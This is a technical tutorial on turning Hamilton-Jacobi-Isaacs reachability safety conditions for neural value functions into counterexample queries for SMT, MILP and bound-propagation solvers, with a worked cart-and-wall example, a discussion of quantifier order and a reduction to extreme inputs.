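# Encoding Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs safety conditions on neural value functions as solver queries

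## The safety game, its value function and what a solver can answer

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a controller can keep a machine out of danger despite any bounded disturbance. The machine might be an aircraft, a car or a walking robot, and the disturbance might be wind, an error in the engineer's model, or an uncooperative second vehicle. The method yields a value function, whose sign at each state shows whether that state is safe.

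Computing the value function exactly becomes impractical once the state has more than a few components, so researchers approximate it with neural networks. Training does not guarantee that the approximation is correct, so several groups use an automated solver (a program that searches for numbers satisfying a formula) to try to prove that the network never labels an unsafe state as safe. This requires translating a statement about a contest between two players into the restricted kind of formula that solvers accept.

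### The game and its value

Let x be the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. It moves according to

x' = f(x, u, d),

where x' is the rate of change of x, the controller picks the control u from a set U at every instant, and an adversary picks the disturbance d from a set D. A function g marks the danger: g(x) is at or below 0 exactly on the unsafe set. Engineers usually take g to be the distance to that set, with a minus sign inside it.

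When the system runs for a time τ, the smallest value that g takes along the way measures how close the system came to the unsafe set. If this value is at or below 0, the system entered the set. The controller tries to make the value large and the adversary tries to make it small. V(τ, x) is the value that results when the system starts at x and both sides play optimally, so V is the worst-case closest approach over the time remaining. With no time left, V(0, x) = g(x). V never exceeds g, because the starting point counts too, and V never increases as τ grows.

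The states with V(τ, x) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the states from which the adversary can force the system into the unsafe set within time τ. These states count as unsafe, so the control maximises V and the disturbance minimises it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), V ≤ 0 instead marks the safe states, so converting between the two conventions requires changing the signs of V and g and swapping the maximum and minimum.

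V is defined over whole trajectories, so its definition is awkward to check. Dynamic programming turns the definition into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) variational inequality, a condition on V and its derivatives at each state. V is the solution of this inequality in a generalised sense that allows V to have kinks.

### A cart and a wall

A cart small enough to solve by hand shows all of this. Its position is x1, its velocity is x2, and there is a wall at x1 = 0:

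x1' = x2, x2' = u + d, with u in [−1, 1] and d in [−0.5, 0.5].

The unsafe set is x1 ≤ 0, so g(x) = x1. A negative x2 means that the cart is heading for the wall.

Suppose it is. The controller brakes with u = 1, the adversary pushes back with d = −0.5, and a net deceleration of 0.5 remains. A cart with speed |x2| and deceleration a stops after a distance x2²/(2a), which here is just x2². It comes to rest at x1 − x2². If x2 is zero or positive, the controller can keep the cart from ever turning back, and the closest approach is where the cart is now. Given enough time,

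V(x) = x1 − x2² when x2 < 0, and V(x) = x1 otherwise.

This assumed that full braking and full pushing are the best choices, which takes one more step to check. If the controller holds u = 1, the acceleration is at least 0.5 whatever the adversary does, so after a time s the position is at least x1 + x2·s + s²/4. For a cart heading for the wall, the smallest value of that expression is x1 − x2², at s = 2|x2|. If instead the adversary holds d = −0.5, the acceleration is at most 0.5 whatever the controller does, so at that same moment the position is at most x1 − x2². The controller can guarantee this much and the adversary can prevent anything better. ("Enough time" means τ ≥ 2|x2|. With less, the cart is still rolling when the clock stops, and V = x1 + x2·τ + τ²/4.)

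A cart moving at x2 = −1 is safe from x1 = 1.5, where V = 0.5. From x1 = 0.8, V = −0.2, so the adversary can force a crash even though the cart is still clear of the wall and g is positive. Without the disturbance, the braking distance would be 0.5 and the cart would stop in time.

### Networks in place of grids

Few systems can be solved with a calculation like that. The traditional alternative is to solve the HJI condition numerically on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per axis, the cart needs 10,000 points and a system with nine state variables needs 10^18. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit of direct grid methods at about five variables.

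DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training needs no examples of correct values. It samples states uniformly at random and penalises the residual, the amount by which the network and its derivatives miss the HJI condition. A second penalty applies at τ = 0, where the correct value is g. Training starts at τ = 0 and gradually increases the time remaining, so that the known values propagate to larger τ. Because the residual contains the gradient of V, Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions. The more common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), gives a piecewise linear network whose gradient jumps between pieces. They demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional narrow passage problem.

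In practice the residual is not zero. Givens and colleagues explain that a positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, so that unsafe states are marked as safe, while a negative residual only makes the network too cautious. The DeepReach loss penalises both equally. Yang and colleagues show the consequence on a double integrator (the cart without its disturbance), where the network marked too large a region as safe after pre-training.

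Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved that the network converges uniformly to the true V if the largest residual over the whole domain goes to zero, provided that the HJI condition has a smooth solution. But training measures the residual only at sampled points, so the largest residual over the whole domain is unknown. Hofgard's own experiments on two aircraft used 65,000 points per step, and a DeepReach network trained for 100,000 epochs was still visibly off when the aircraft faced each other, a case where accuracy matters.

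Uniform sampling can miss small faults in a value function. If the network for the cart is wrong only on a square of side 0.001, inside a region of area 4, then 65,000 uniform samples miss the square about 98% of the time. In nine dimensions, the same number of samples will almost certainly miss a fault that spans a tenth of the range along every axis, because it fills only a billionth of the volume. A search that follows gradients towards violations does better than blind sampling but can also miss them. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that such a search can report no violation while unsafe states remain, because it explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points.

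Samples support a proof when something else bounds the function between them. For example, if V cannot change by more than a known amount over a known distance, a fine enough grid is sufficient. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes values on a finite grid and accounts for the discretisation error to obtain sound bounds over the continuous state space. Without such a bound, finitely many samples can give at most a probabilistic guarantee.

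### What solvers take

To prove that a property holds for every state x in a region, one gives the solver a counterexample query, which is a search for an x in the region where the property fails. If no such x exists, the property holds throughout the region. If one does, the solver returns it, and the trainer can use it as a new training point.

For the cart, one requirement on a candidate value function W is that it never labels a state inside the wall as safe. To check this, we query the solver for x1 and x2 with W(x) > 0 and x1 ≤ 0. For W = x1 + 0.1 − x2², the solver can return x1 = −0.05, x2 = 0, where W is 0.05. For W = x1 − x2², no such state exists, since W > 0 implies x1 > x2². Three families of solver can process such queries, and they differ mainly in which functions they accept.

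Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept the widest range of queries. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines the SMT problem as whether a formula without quantifiers has a solution. The formula may combine nonlinear comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". If formulas can contain sines, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. The paper's procedures therefore return either "unsat", which is exact, or "δ-sat", which means only that the formula has a solution after every comparison is loosened by a small δ. This suits verification because "unsat" is the answer that proves the property, though a reported counterexample may be spurious.

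Because a δ-complete procedure loosens the constraints by δ, an exactly correct value function can be harder to certify than a slightly pessimistic one. In the cart example, the query "x1 − x2² > 0 and x1 ≤ 0" has no solution, but at x1 = x2 = 0 the first condition fails only because its inequality is strict. The procedure may therefore return "δ-sat" however small δ is. If the candidate is lowered to x1 − x2² − 0.01, the two conditions contradict each other by a margin of 0.01, so the procedure must return "unsat" for any δ below 0.005.

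The procedure that Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) describe in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* starts from a box of candidate states, discards the parts that cannot contain a solution, splits what remains and repeats. The computing time grows quickly. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) applied the SMT solver dReal to a double integrator and a network with a single layer of 16 sine units. Certifying that the network lay within 0.30 of the true value took 1,367 seconds. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. They retrained the network near that counterexample and certified 0.27, then 0.243 in 5,537 seconds, but could not certify a tighter tolerance. Finding a counterexample is often faster than proving that none exists, because a proof must cover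 the entire domain.

The second family solves mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are systems of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form exactly. Let a unit receive z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose z lies between known bounds l < 0 and h > 0. Add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

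These constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. Yang and colleagues encode a whole network this way, add the negated property, and search for any x that satisfies all the constraints. If the program is infeasible, the property holds.

The dynamics and g must be piecewise linear as well. The cart's own V is not piecewise linear because of its x2² term, although a ReLU network can approximate the parabola with straight pieces. Clement and colleagues use the same kind of program and replace the system's dynamics with a ReLU network. Their safety guarantee assumes that the network matches the real dynamics throughout the certified set. Running time is again a problem. Yang and colleagues report more than two hours for a relatively small value network on a system with four state variables.

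The third family combines certified bounds with branch-and-bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. To prove that F(x) > 0 on a box, the tool constructs a linear function that lies below F on the whole box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is quick to compute. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box. Otherwise the tool cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, where the linear bound will usually be tighter. Suppose we want to confirm that V is positive for every cart with x1 between 1.2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 0. On that range −x2² is never below x2, so V is at least x1 + x2, which has its minimum of 0.2 at the corner x1 = 1.2, x2 = −1. V is therefore positive on the whole box, and the tool does not need to split it.

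The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown". It accepts sines and products, and it can bound a network's gradient as well as its output, which matters for any condition that involves the derivatives of V. Li and colleagues argue that SMT and MILP methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, on which their tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Yang and colleagues had considered the same choice and kept the basic MILP, arguing that it does better than the advanced verifiers when networks and input dimensions are small. Both views can be right if the better method depends on problem size, but this leaves no default choice for a small safety problem.

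### The control inside the formula

All these tools look for one assignment: a single list of numbers that makes a formula true. The condition that makes a value function trustworthy has a different shape. Write p for the gradient of V, so that p · f(x, u, d) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Leaving aside the dependence on time, the controller needs at each state some control that stops V from falling whatever the adversary does:

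there is a u in U such that, for all d in D, p · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0.

For the cart at x1 = 1.5, x2 = −1, the gradient is (1, 2) and the rate is −1 + 2(u + d). With u = 1 the rate is 0 at worst, so the condition holds. Any smaller u makes the rate negative when d = −0.5.

To prove the condition at every state, we negate it, which flips each quantifier. The query is then to find a state x such that, for all u in U, there is a d in D with p · f(x, u, d) < 0. The solver can search for x and d because both are numbers, but the "for all u" between them is harder to handle. If we ignore it and let the solver choose u as well, the solver can return u = 0 and d = 0 at the same state, which gives a rate of −1. This satisfies the formula, but it shows only that V decreases when the controller does not brake, which is not evidence against V.

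*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) shows that an algorithm can decide, up to an error of δ, any sentence over the reals whose quantifiers all range over bounded intervals. However, Kong and colleagues observed in 2018 that work on δ-decisions had concentrated on formulas without quantifiers, and that the general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 offered limited support for quantified ones. Their own procedure handles formulas of the form "there is an x such that for all y" by repeatedly searching for a y that rules out part of the remaining box of x. Each search is itself a solver call, and their experiments covered global optimisation and the synthesis of stability certificates. Our query has one more layer, the "there is a d" inside the "for all u", so it does not match their form until we eliminate d. For the tools that people use on neural value functions, we must also eliminate the "for all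 u" without changing which states count as counterexamples.

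## From strategies over time to quantifiers at a single state

The condition "there is a u such that, for all d, p · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0" concerns one state at one instant. V comes from a game that runs for a time τ, in which each side chooses a signal, which gives its input at every moment. To get from the game to the condition, we have to decide what each side knows about the other's choices, because this determines the order of the quantifiers.

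### What the disturbance may know

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs started the theory of such games in the 1950s with problems of pursuit and evasion. The players have to react to each other, and Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, notes that a reacting strategy and the value of the game are both difficult to define exactly.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, compare four possible rules:

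- Open loop: both sides fix their whole signals in advance, without knowing the other's.
- State feedback: each side picks its input at every moment from the current state.
- Nonanticipative strategies: the disturbance also sees the control's past and present inputs.
- Anticipative strategies: the disturbance sees the control's future inputs as well.

They adopt the third. A strategy β takes a control signal u and returns a disturbance signal β[u]. It is nonanticipative if, whenever two control signals agree up to a time s, the resulting disturbance signals also agree up to s. Agreement here ignores isolated instants. For the cart, the rule β[u](s) = −u(s)/2 is nonanticipative, and so is a delayed version that uses u(s − 0.1). A rule that uses u(s + 0.1) is not, because two control signals can agree until s and differ a moment later.

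Knowing the evader's future moves can change who wins. Suppose a pursuer must block one of two exits during the first second, and the evader tries to leave by one of them in the next. An anticipative pursuer always blocks the exit the evader will choose, but a nonanticipative pursuer has to commit first, so the evader takes the other exit.

With nonanticipative strategies, the value of the game is

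V(τ, x) = inf over β, sup over u, of the smallest g(x(s)) for s between 0 and τ,

where "inf" and "sup" are a minimum and a maximum that the players may only be able to approach.

Real controllers use state feedback, so the second rule would describe them better. Mitchell and colleagues did not use it because it is hard to turn into a differential equation. (Frankowska and Quincampoix, in *Isaacs' equations for value-functions of differential games*, proved that value functions under feedback strategies solve HJI equations in a generalised sense, for games whose payoff depends on the state at a fixed end time.) Mitchell and colleagues had to favour one side, and they chose the disturbance because overestimating the unsafe set is the safer error. The value under nonanticipative strategies never exceeds the value under state feedback, so a state that is safe in this game is also safe for a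 feedback controller.

The game is somewhat pessimistic. For example, an engineer who does not know a vehicle's mass can treat it as a disturbance, but the game then lets the mass jump at every instant.

### Shrinking the game to one instant

In the formula for V the disturbance's choice comes first, while in the Hamiltonian the control's choice comes first. The two agree because the disturbance chooses a rule β that assigns a reply to every u, which amounts to choosing d after u. For any function h(u, d) and any rule β, h(u, β(u)) is at least the min over d of h(u, d), so the control can secure at least the max over u of the min over d. The disturbance can hold the control to exactly that value with the rule that answers each u with the d that minimizes h(u, d).

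Dynamic programming applies this to a short initial stretch of the game. If both sides play well for a time σ and then continue optimally from wherever they are,

V(τ, x) = inf over β, sup over u, of min{ smallest g(x(s)) for s up to σ, V(τ − σ, x(σ)) }.

Suppose that V is smooth near x and that V(τ, x) < g(x), so that the closest approach still lies ahead. For small σ the first term is then too large to matter. The state moves by about σ · f(x, u, d), so the second term is about

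V(τ, x) + σ · (p · f(x, u, d) − ∂V/∂τ).

Subtract V(τ, x), divide by σ and let σ shrink to zero. What remains is

∂V/∂τ = max over u, min over d, of p · f(x, u, d) = H(x, p).

The rest of the game now enters only through the gradient p. For the cart at x1 = 1.5, x2 = −1, the rate under best play was 0, so H = 0. This is consistent with a value that no longer changes with τ.

The remaining case is V = g, where the closest approach is the present one. V cannot increase with τ, so the equation becomes ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, p)}, which also covers the first case. Mitchell and colleagues obtain the minimum by letting the disturbance scale the speed of the whole system by any factor between 0 and 1. The disturbance chooses 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive, which gives min{0, H}. If it could not freeze the system this way, the controller could drive through the unsafe set and out the other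 side before the time horizon ends, and the trajectory would count as safe.

This derivation replaced signals by single inputs without justification. Solanki and colleagues supply the missing argument in the appendix to CARe. Suppose that at some state every u has a reply d that makes V fall short by at least θ. By continuity, the same d still works, with a slightly smaller margin, against all controls close to that u. Since U is closed and bounded, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it. The disturbance can therefore play the reply for the first neighbourhood that contains the current control. This strategy is nonanticipative, and it succeeds for a short time whatever the control does. In the opposite case, a single u beats every d by a margin, so the controller can hold that u and, unlike the disturbance, needs no rule for responding to its opponent.

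V has no gradient at a kink, so the theory replaces it there with smooth functions that touch it from above or below, each of which must satisfy a one-sided inequality. A function that meets these conditions is called a viscosity solution. Bardi (2016), in *PDEs for differential games*, credits Craig Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis with the 1984 result that the value of a game with nonanticipative strategies solves its HJI equation in this sense.

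### The condition and its negation

Let W be a candidate value function that does not depend on time, such as a trained network, and let p(x) be its gradient. The condition over a region is

for all x in the region, there is a u in U such that, for all d in D, p(x) · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0.

The counterexample query is its negation:

there is an x in the region such that, for all u in U, there is a d in D with p(x) · f(x, u, d) < 0.

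The solver can treat x as an ordinary unknown. But d is chosen after u and may be different for each u, while an unknown in a solver has only one value. If the controller had three controls, the query could contain three unknowns d1, d2 and d3, one for each control, and require all three rates to be negative at the same x. An interval of controls would need infinitely many copies of d, but for many systems a few extreme controls are enough.

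In a counterexample, the disturbance d can depend on the control u. A query for an x and a single d such that the rate is negative for all u swaps this order of play. It is stricter in general, because one disturbance must defeat every control, so fewer states satisfy it and the solver may report that no counterexample exists when there are many. The swap causes no error for the cart, because d = −0.5 is the worst disturbance against every u when the cart is heading for the wall.

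### When the order of play matters

For any function h(u, d), the max over u of the min over d never exceeds the min over d of the max over u. To prove it, fix any u0 and d0. Then

min over d of h(u0, d) ≤ h(u0, d0) ≤ max over u of h(u, d0).

The left side does not depend on d0 and the right side does not depend on u0, so the inequality still holds when we choose u0 to maximize the left side and d0 to minimize the right side. This means the player who moves second has the advantage.

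The gap can be large. Consider the system x' = (u − d)², with both inputs in [−1, 1] and p = 1. If the control moves first, the disturbance can match it and make the rate 0, so the max-min is 0. If the disturbance moves first, the control picks the endpoint farther from d, and the rate is (1 + |d|)². The disturbance minimizes this rate with d = 0, so the min-max is 1.

Adding a drift shows the consequences of a mistake. Let x' = (u − d)² − 0.5, with x ≤ 0 unsafe. A disturbance that copies the control makes x fall at a rate of 0.5, so from x = 1 the state reaches the unsafe set in two seconds. The candidate W = x, whose gradient is 1, labels every positive x as safe forever. Three similar-looking queries handle this candidate quite differently.

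| Query: find... | Result for W = x | What "no solution" would prove |
|---|---|---|
| x such that, for all u, there is a d with a negative rate | Every x is a counterexample | Some control works even if the disturbance sees it |
| x and d such that, for all u, the rate is negative | No solution | Some control works if it can see the disturbance first |
| x, u and d with a negative rate | Every x, for example with u = d = 0 | Every control works |

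The second query certifies a false safety claim. Mistakenly swapping the quantifier order favours the control, which raises the Hamiltonian, shrinks the computed unsafe set and labels unsafe states as safe. The third query never certifies an invalid function, but it rejects some valid ones, as it did for the cart.

The swapped order would be right for a controller that measures the disturbance before acting. The correct order can be very pessimistic, though. Suppose the disturbance cannot see the current control, and the controller switches randomly between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The average of (u − d)² is then 1 + d², so the state rises on average by at least 0.5 per second. In this example, the disturbance's extra information determines whether the state crashes, although CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a small advantage that makes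 the unsafe set slightly more conservative.

Isaacs' condition requires the two orders to give the same result for every x and p. It holds whenever the dynamics split into a part with u and a part with d, because each side then optimises its own part independently. Control-affine and disturbance-affine dynamics, such as the cart's, split this way. CMU Intent Lab notes that the optimal control is then equivalent to state feedback, so the disturbance gains no advantage from the information it is given.

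Isaacs' condition also holds, by the classical minimax theorem, when U and D are convex and f is affine in u for each fixed d and affine in d for each fixed u. *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (Yang, Gim and Kim, 2026) studies games with a running cost and assumes that the payoff curves upwards in the minimiser's input and downwards in the maximiser's, which gives a unique point where neither player gains by changing its input. A safety game has no running cost, so p · f would have to curve this way for both p and −p, which leaves only the affine case. That case includes products of the two inputs, such as x' = u · d with both inputs in [−1, 1], where both orders of min and max give 0, although such products complicate the reduction to extreme inputs.

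### Keeping the quantifiers

The most direct approach is to give the formula unchanged to an algorithm that handles quantifiers. Such an algorithm exists if the formula contains only polynomials, because Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic (addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and quantifiers over the reals) is decidable. His method, quantifier elimination, turns a formula with quantifiers into an equivalent one without them. For the rate (u − d)² − c with both inputs in [−1, 1], elimination turns "there is a u such that, for all d, the rate is at least 0" into c ≤ 0, and the swapped formula, "for all d there is a u", into c ≤ 1.

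A ReLU network fits into this framework because each unit is a choice between two linear cases, so with polynomial dynamics the whole HJI condition is exactly decidable. This result is mostly of theoretical value because of the running time. According to *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, general quantifier elimination takes at least doubly exponential time, even when all the formulas are linear. The function 2^(2^n) is 256 at n = 3 and more than four billion at n = 5. Kong and colleagues report the same growth for the standard method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, and point out that it cannot handle functions such as sines.

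Sines make the problem undecidable because sin(πn) = 0 exactly when n is a whole number, so a formula with sines can express equations over the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. Whether the problem is decidable with the exponential function, which tanh units use, has been an open question for decades.

Solanki and colleagues write that SMT with nonlinear real arithmetic is undecidable in general. This is false if "nonlinear real arithmetic" has its usual meaning of polynomials, which are decidable by Tarski's theorem. It is true for formulas that combine polynomials with sines over unbounded variables. CARe's queries contain sines because its network uses them, but the argument above does not apply because their states and times are bounded, and a bounded range contains only finitely many whole numbers. For bounded variables, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* establishes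 undecidability when formulas may contain any computable function. That result is enough to support Solanki and colleagues' conclusion that no exact procedure can handle arbitrary HJ equations.

Allowing an error of δ restores decidability when the variables are bounded. The same work shows that deciding a bounded formula with sines and exponentials is then NP-complete if all its quantifiers are "there is". Each switch between "there is" and "for all" can raise the problem by one level in the hierarchy above NP. The HJI query has three blocks of quantifiers (x, then u, then d), so it is at the third level. A proposed solution to an NP problem is quick to check, but checking a proposed counterexample x to the HJI condition still requires deciding whether every u has a reply d.

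### Proposing a control and refuting it

The problem is much smaller at a single state, where the gradient p is a list of numbers and the network no longer appears in the query. The question "is there a u such that, for all d, the rate is at least 0?" has the exists-forall form that Kong and colleagues handle.

A simple procedure proposes a u, looks for a d that refutes it, and uses that d to choose the next u. This must end if there are finitely many controls, but it may not if u ranges over an interval. For the rate (u − d)² − 0.5, for example, d = 1 refutes u = 1, d = 0.999 refutes u = 0.999, and so on. Kong and colleagues therefore use each refutation to shrink a box of controls. On the half-interval from 0 to 1, d = 0 rules out every u below about 0.71 and d = 1 rules out every u above about 0.29, which leaves none. In the same way, d = 0 and d = −1 rule out the negative half, so no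 control works and the state is a counterexample.

The search for a refuting d is accurate only up to some error, so it can return a d that refutes nothing. The box then stops shrinking and the procedure may accept a wrong control. To prevent this, Kong and colleagues require the refutation to violate the condition by at least ε, which is smaller than the overall tolerance δ, and run the search with an error δ' smaller than ε. In their experiments, ε was 0.99δ and δ' was 0.98δ.

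Verification has to cover a region of states, and there are two ways to do this with an exists-forall query. The first is to look for one control that works for a whole box of states: "there is a u such that, for all x in the box and all d, the rate is at least 0." If no such u exists, the verifier splits the box and tries again. The second is to search for a counterexample. If the worst disturbance is always one of a few known values, say d1 and d2, the query becomes "there is an x such that, for all u, the rate is negative with d1 or negative with d2". Kong and colleagues' normal form covers this query because it allows an "or" inside a "for all".

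The two differ in which answer counts as a proof. The second needs "unsat", which is exact, while the first needs "δ-sat". If the formula requires only a nonnegative rate, "δ-sat" guarantees only that the rate is at least −δ, so the formula must require a rate of at least δ instead. The cart's exact value function does not meet this requirement, because its rate under best play is 0 whenever the cart is heading for the wall. Lowering the function by a constant does not help, because the gradient stays the same. The steeper function x1 − 1.1·x2² has a best-play rate of 0.1·|x2|, which leaves a margin except near x2 = 0.

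The stability certificates in Kong and colleagues' experiments illustrate the same point. Their formula for a pendulum demands that the certificate exceed 0.5 and that its rate of change stay below −0.5. With δ = 0.05, a "δ-sat" answer therefore proves the exact condition. Their formula for a second system, the damped Mathieu equation, demands only the correct signs, so the solver's answer alone leaves a gap of 0.05. (The coefficients it returned do satisfy the exact condition, as a calculation by hand confirms.)

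Both problems had three unknown coefficients. The pendulum, with two variables under the "for all", took 44 seconds on a 2017 laptop, and the Mathieu system, with three, took 27. Kong and colleagues also ran 24 optimisation problems at δ = 0.0001, nearly all with two variables. Most took less than a second, and the slowest took 53 seconds. For the Ackley function, a standard test with many local minima, the time rose from 0.06 seconds in two dimensions to 8.2 in four. Improving each refutation by local optimisation before using it cut the four-dimensional time to 0.19 seconds but slowed three of the other problems.

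Unlike these formulas, CARe's queries contain a neural network. They have no quantifier over u, because Solanki and colleagues write the Hamiltonian into the formula as an expression. Even so, their solver was slow on a network of 16 units. An exists-forall query over a region would include the network's gradient in every search for a refutation.

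## Replacing bounded controls and disturbances by their extreme values

Searching for a control that satisfies the safety condition under every disturbance is slow and, for many machines, unnecessary. If the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly, the gradient of V determines the best control and the worst disturbance at each state. Bansal and Tomlin point out that most mechanical systems have this form, so a formula gives their Hamiltonian.

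The form is

x' = f0(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d.

The drift f0 is the motion when the controls and disturbances are all zero. Column i of G is the direction in which control i pushes the state, and the columns of E are the directions in which the disturbances push it. All three can depend on x in any way. For the cart, f0 = (x2, 0) and G = E = (0, 1).

### Why the corners are enough

Taking the product with the gradient p gives

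p · f = p · f0 + a · u + b · d, where a = Gᵀp and b = Eᵀp.

The entry a_i is the rate at which V rises per unit of control i. At a fixed state, a and b are fixed numbers, and u and d appear in separate terms. The disturbance therefore does best by minimising b · d whatever the control does, and the control does best by maximising a · u:

For a control u in U and a disturbance d in D, the Hamiltonian is H = p · f0 + (max over u in U of a · u) + (min over d in D of b · d).

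The remaining step is to maximise a · u. The set U must be closed and bounded, or there may be no maximum. If the cart's control had to satisfy −1 < u < 1, the controller could get arbitrarily close to full braking but never reach it, and no permitted control would stop the cart's exact V from falling. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that U is closed and bounded for systems without a disturbance, and also requires the dynamics to vary continuously with the control.

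Suppose also that U is convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points. An extreme point of U is a point in U that is not the midpoint of two others. The extreme points of a square are its four corners, and those of a disc are the points on its edge.

A linear function on U always reaches its maximum at an extreme point. To prove this, let M be the maximum of a · u, and let F be the set of points in U where a · u = M. (*Construction of the Minimum Time Function Via Reachable Sets* (2015) calls F the supporting face in the direction a.) Let v be the point of F farthest from the origin, and suppose that v were the midpoint of two different points y and z of U. Neither a · y nor a · z exceeds M, and their average is M, so both equal M and both points lie in F. But

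|v|² = (|y|² + |z|²)/2 − |y − z|²/4,

so v is closer to the origin than at least one of y and z. This contradicts the choice of v, so v is an extreme point.

The same argument applies to D with −b in place of a. The condition "there is a u in U such that, for all d in D, the rate is at least 0" is therefore equivalent to the same condition with u and d restricted to extreme points. If U and D have finitely many extreme points, each quantifier ranges over a finite list, and the solver searches for a counterexample x at which, for every extreme point u, some extreme point d makes the rate negative.

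The query must require every control corner to fail at the same state x, because the corner that works can differ from one state to the next. Proving that one fixed corner works throughout a region is also sound, but it rejects value functions that are valid only if the controller brakes in one place and accelerates in another. Omitting some control corners from the query is likewise sound but may reject valid value functions. Omitting a disturbance corner is unsound, because the query may then leave out the disturbance that causes a crash.

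### Boxes, and a faulty candidate for the cart

Most engineering limits apply to each input separately: |u_i| ≤ ū_i and |d_j| ≤ d̄_j. Each term a_i·u_i is then largest when u_i sits at the limit with the same sign as a_i, where it equals ū_i|a_i|. The Hamiltonian is

H = p · f0 + Σ ū_i |(Gᵀp)_i| − Σ d̄_j |(Eᵀp)_j|.

A control that is always at one of its limits is called bang-bang. The formula has one term per input, while the number of corners doubles with each input, so a system with 20 inputs has 20 terms and about a million corners.

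If the control limits are not symmetric, with l ≤ u ≤ h, the control's term is a(l + h)/2 + |a|(h − l)/2. For a range from 0 to ū, this equals ū·max(0, a). If the range excludes 0, the term can be negative. For example, a rocket engine that cannot throttle below 40% has l = 0.4 and h = 1, so its term is 0.4a when a is negative.

*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) considers a game with N separate evader-pursuer pairs, in which each input ranges from 0 to a limit. Each pair has its own distance and energy, so the Hamiltonian is a sum of N terms that can be optimised independently, which the paper does numerically. In a proof, this would be safe for the control, because any permitted u gives a rate no higher than the true maximum. But a search that misses the worst disturbance overestimates the rate and could hide a counterexample.

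For the cart, a and b both equal p2, so H = p1·x2 + |p2| − 0.5|p2|. The candidate

W = x1 − 0.75·x2² when x2 < 0, and W = x1 otherwise,

claims that a cart needs only three quarters of its true stopping distance. When x2 < 0 its gradient is (1, −1.5·x2), and H = x2 + 0.75|x2| = 0.25·x2, which is negative. At (0.75, −1), for example, W = 0 and H = −0.25. Even with full braking, a cart that starts there hits the wall after one second at a speed of 0.5. W labels carts at that speed as safe if they start slightly farther out, although any cart with x1 below 1 crashes.

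Errors in the disturbance term can hide this. The table below shows three versions of the Hamiltonian for candidates of the form x1 − k·x2², with x2 < 0.

| Disturbance term | H | Smallest k that passes | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: −0.5\|p2\| | (k − 1)\|x2\| | 1 | Fails |
| Left out | (2k − 1)\|x2\| | 0.5 | Passes |
| Wrong sign: +0.5\|p2\| | (3k − 1)\|x2\| | 1/3 | Passes |

With the wrong sign, the disturbance helps the controller to brake. In both faulty versions the solver correctly reports that its formula has no solution, so its output doesn't show the mistake. A quick test is to run the query on a candidate known to be wrong, such as this one, and check that the solver finds a counterexample.

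### Other input sets

The support function of a set U gives the largest value of a linear function on U:

h_U(a) = max over u in U of a · u.

Since the minimum of b · d is minus the maximum of −b · d, the Hamiltonian for any closed and bounded input sets is

H = p · f0 + h_U(Gᵀp) − h_D(−Eᵀp).

Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, write the Hamiltonian this way for a controller that tries to reach a target, so their signs are the opposite of those here. Several common sets have simple support functions:

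| Input set | h_U(a) | Best control |
|---|---|---|
| Box, \|u_i\| ≤ ū_i | Σ ū_i\|a_i\| | A corner |
| Shared budget, Σ\|u_i\| ≤ r | r · max \|a_i\| | The whole budget on one input |
| Polytope with vertices v1, ..., vk | max of a · v_j | A vertex |
| Ball, ‖u‖ ≤ r | r‖a‖ | r·a/‖a‖ |
| Ellipsoid, uᵀR⁻¹u ≤ 1 | √(aᵀRa) | Ra/√(aᵀRa) |

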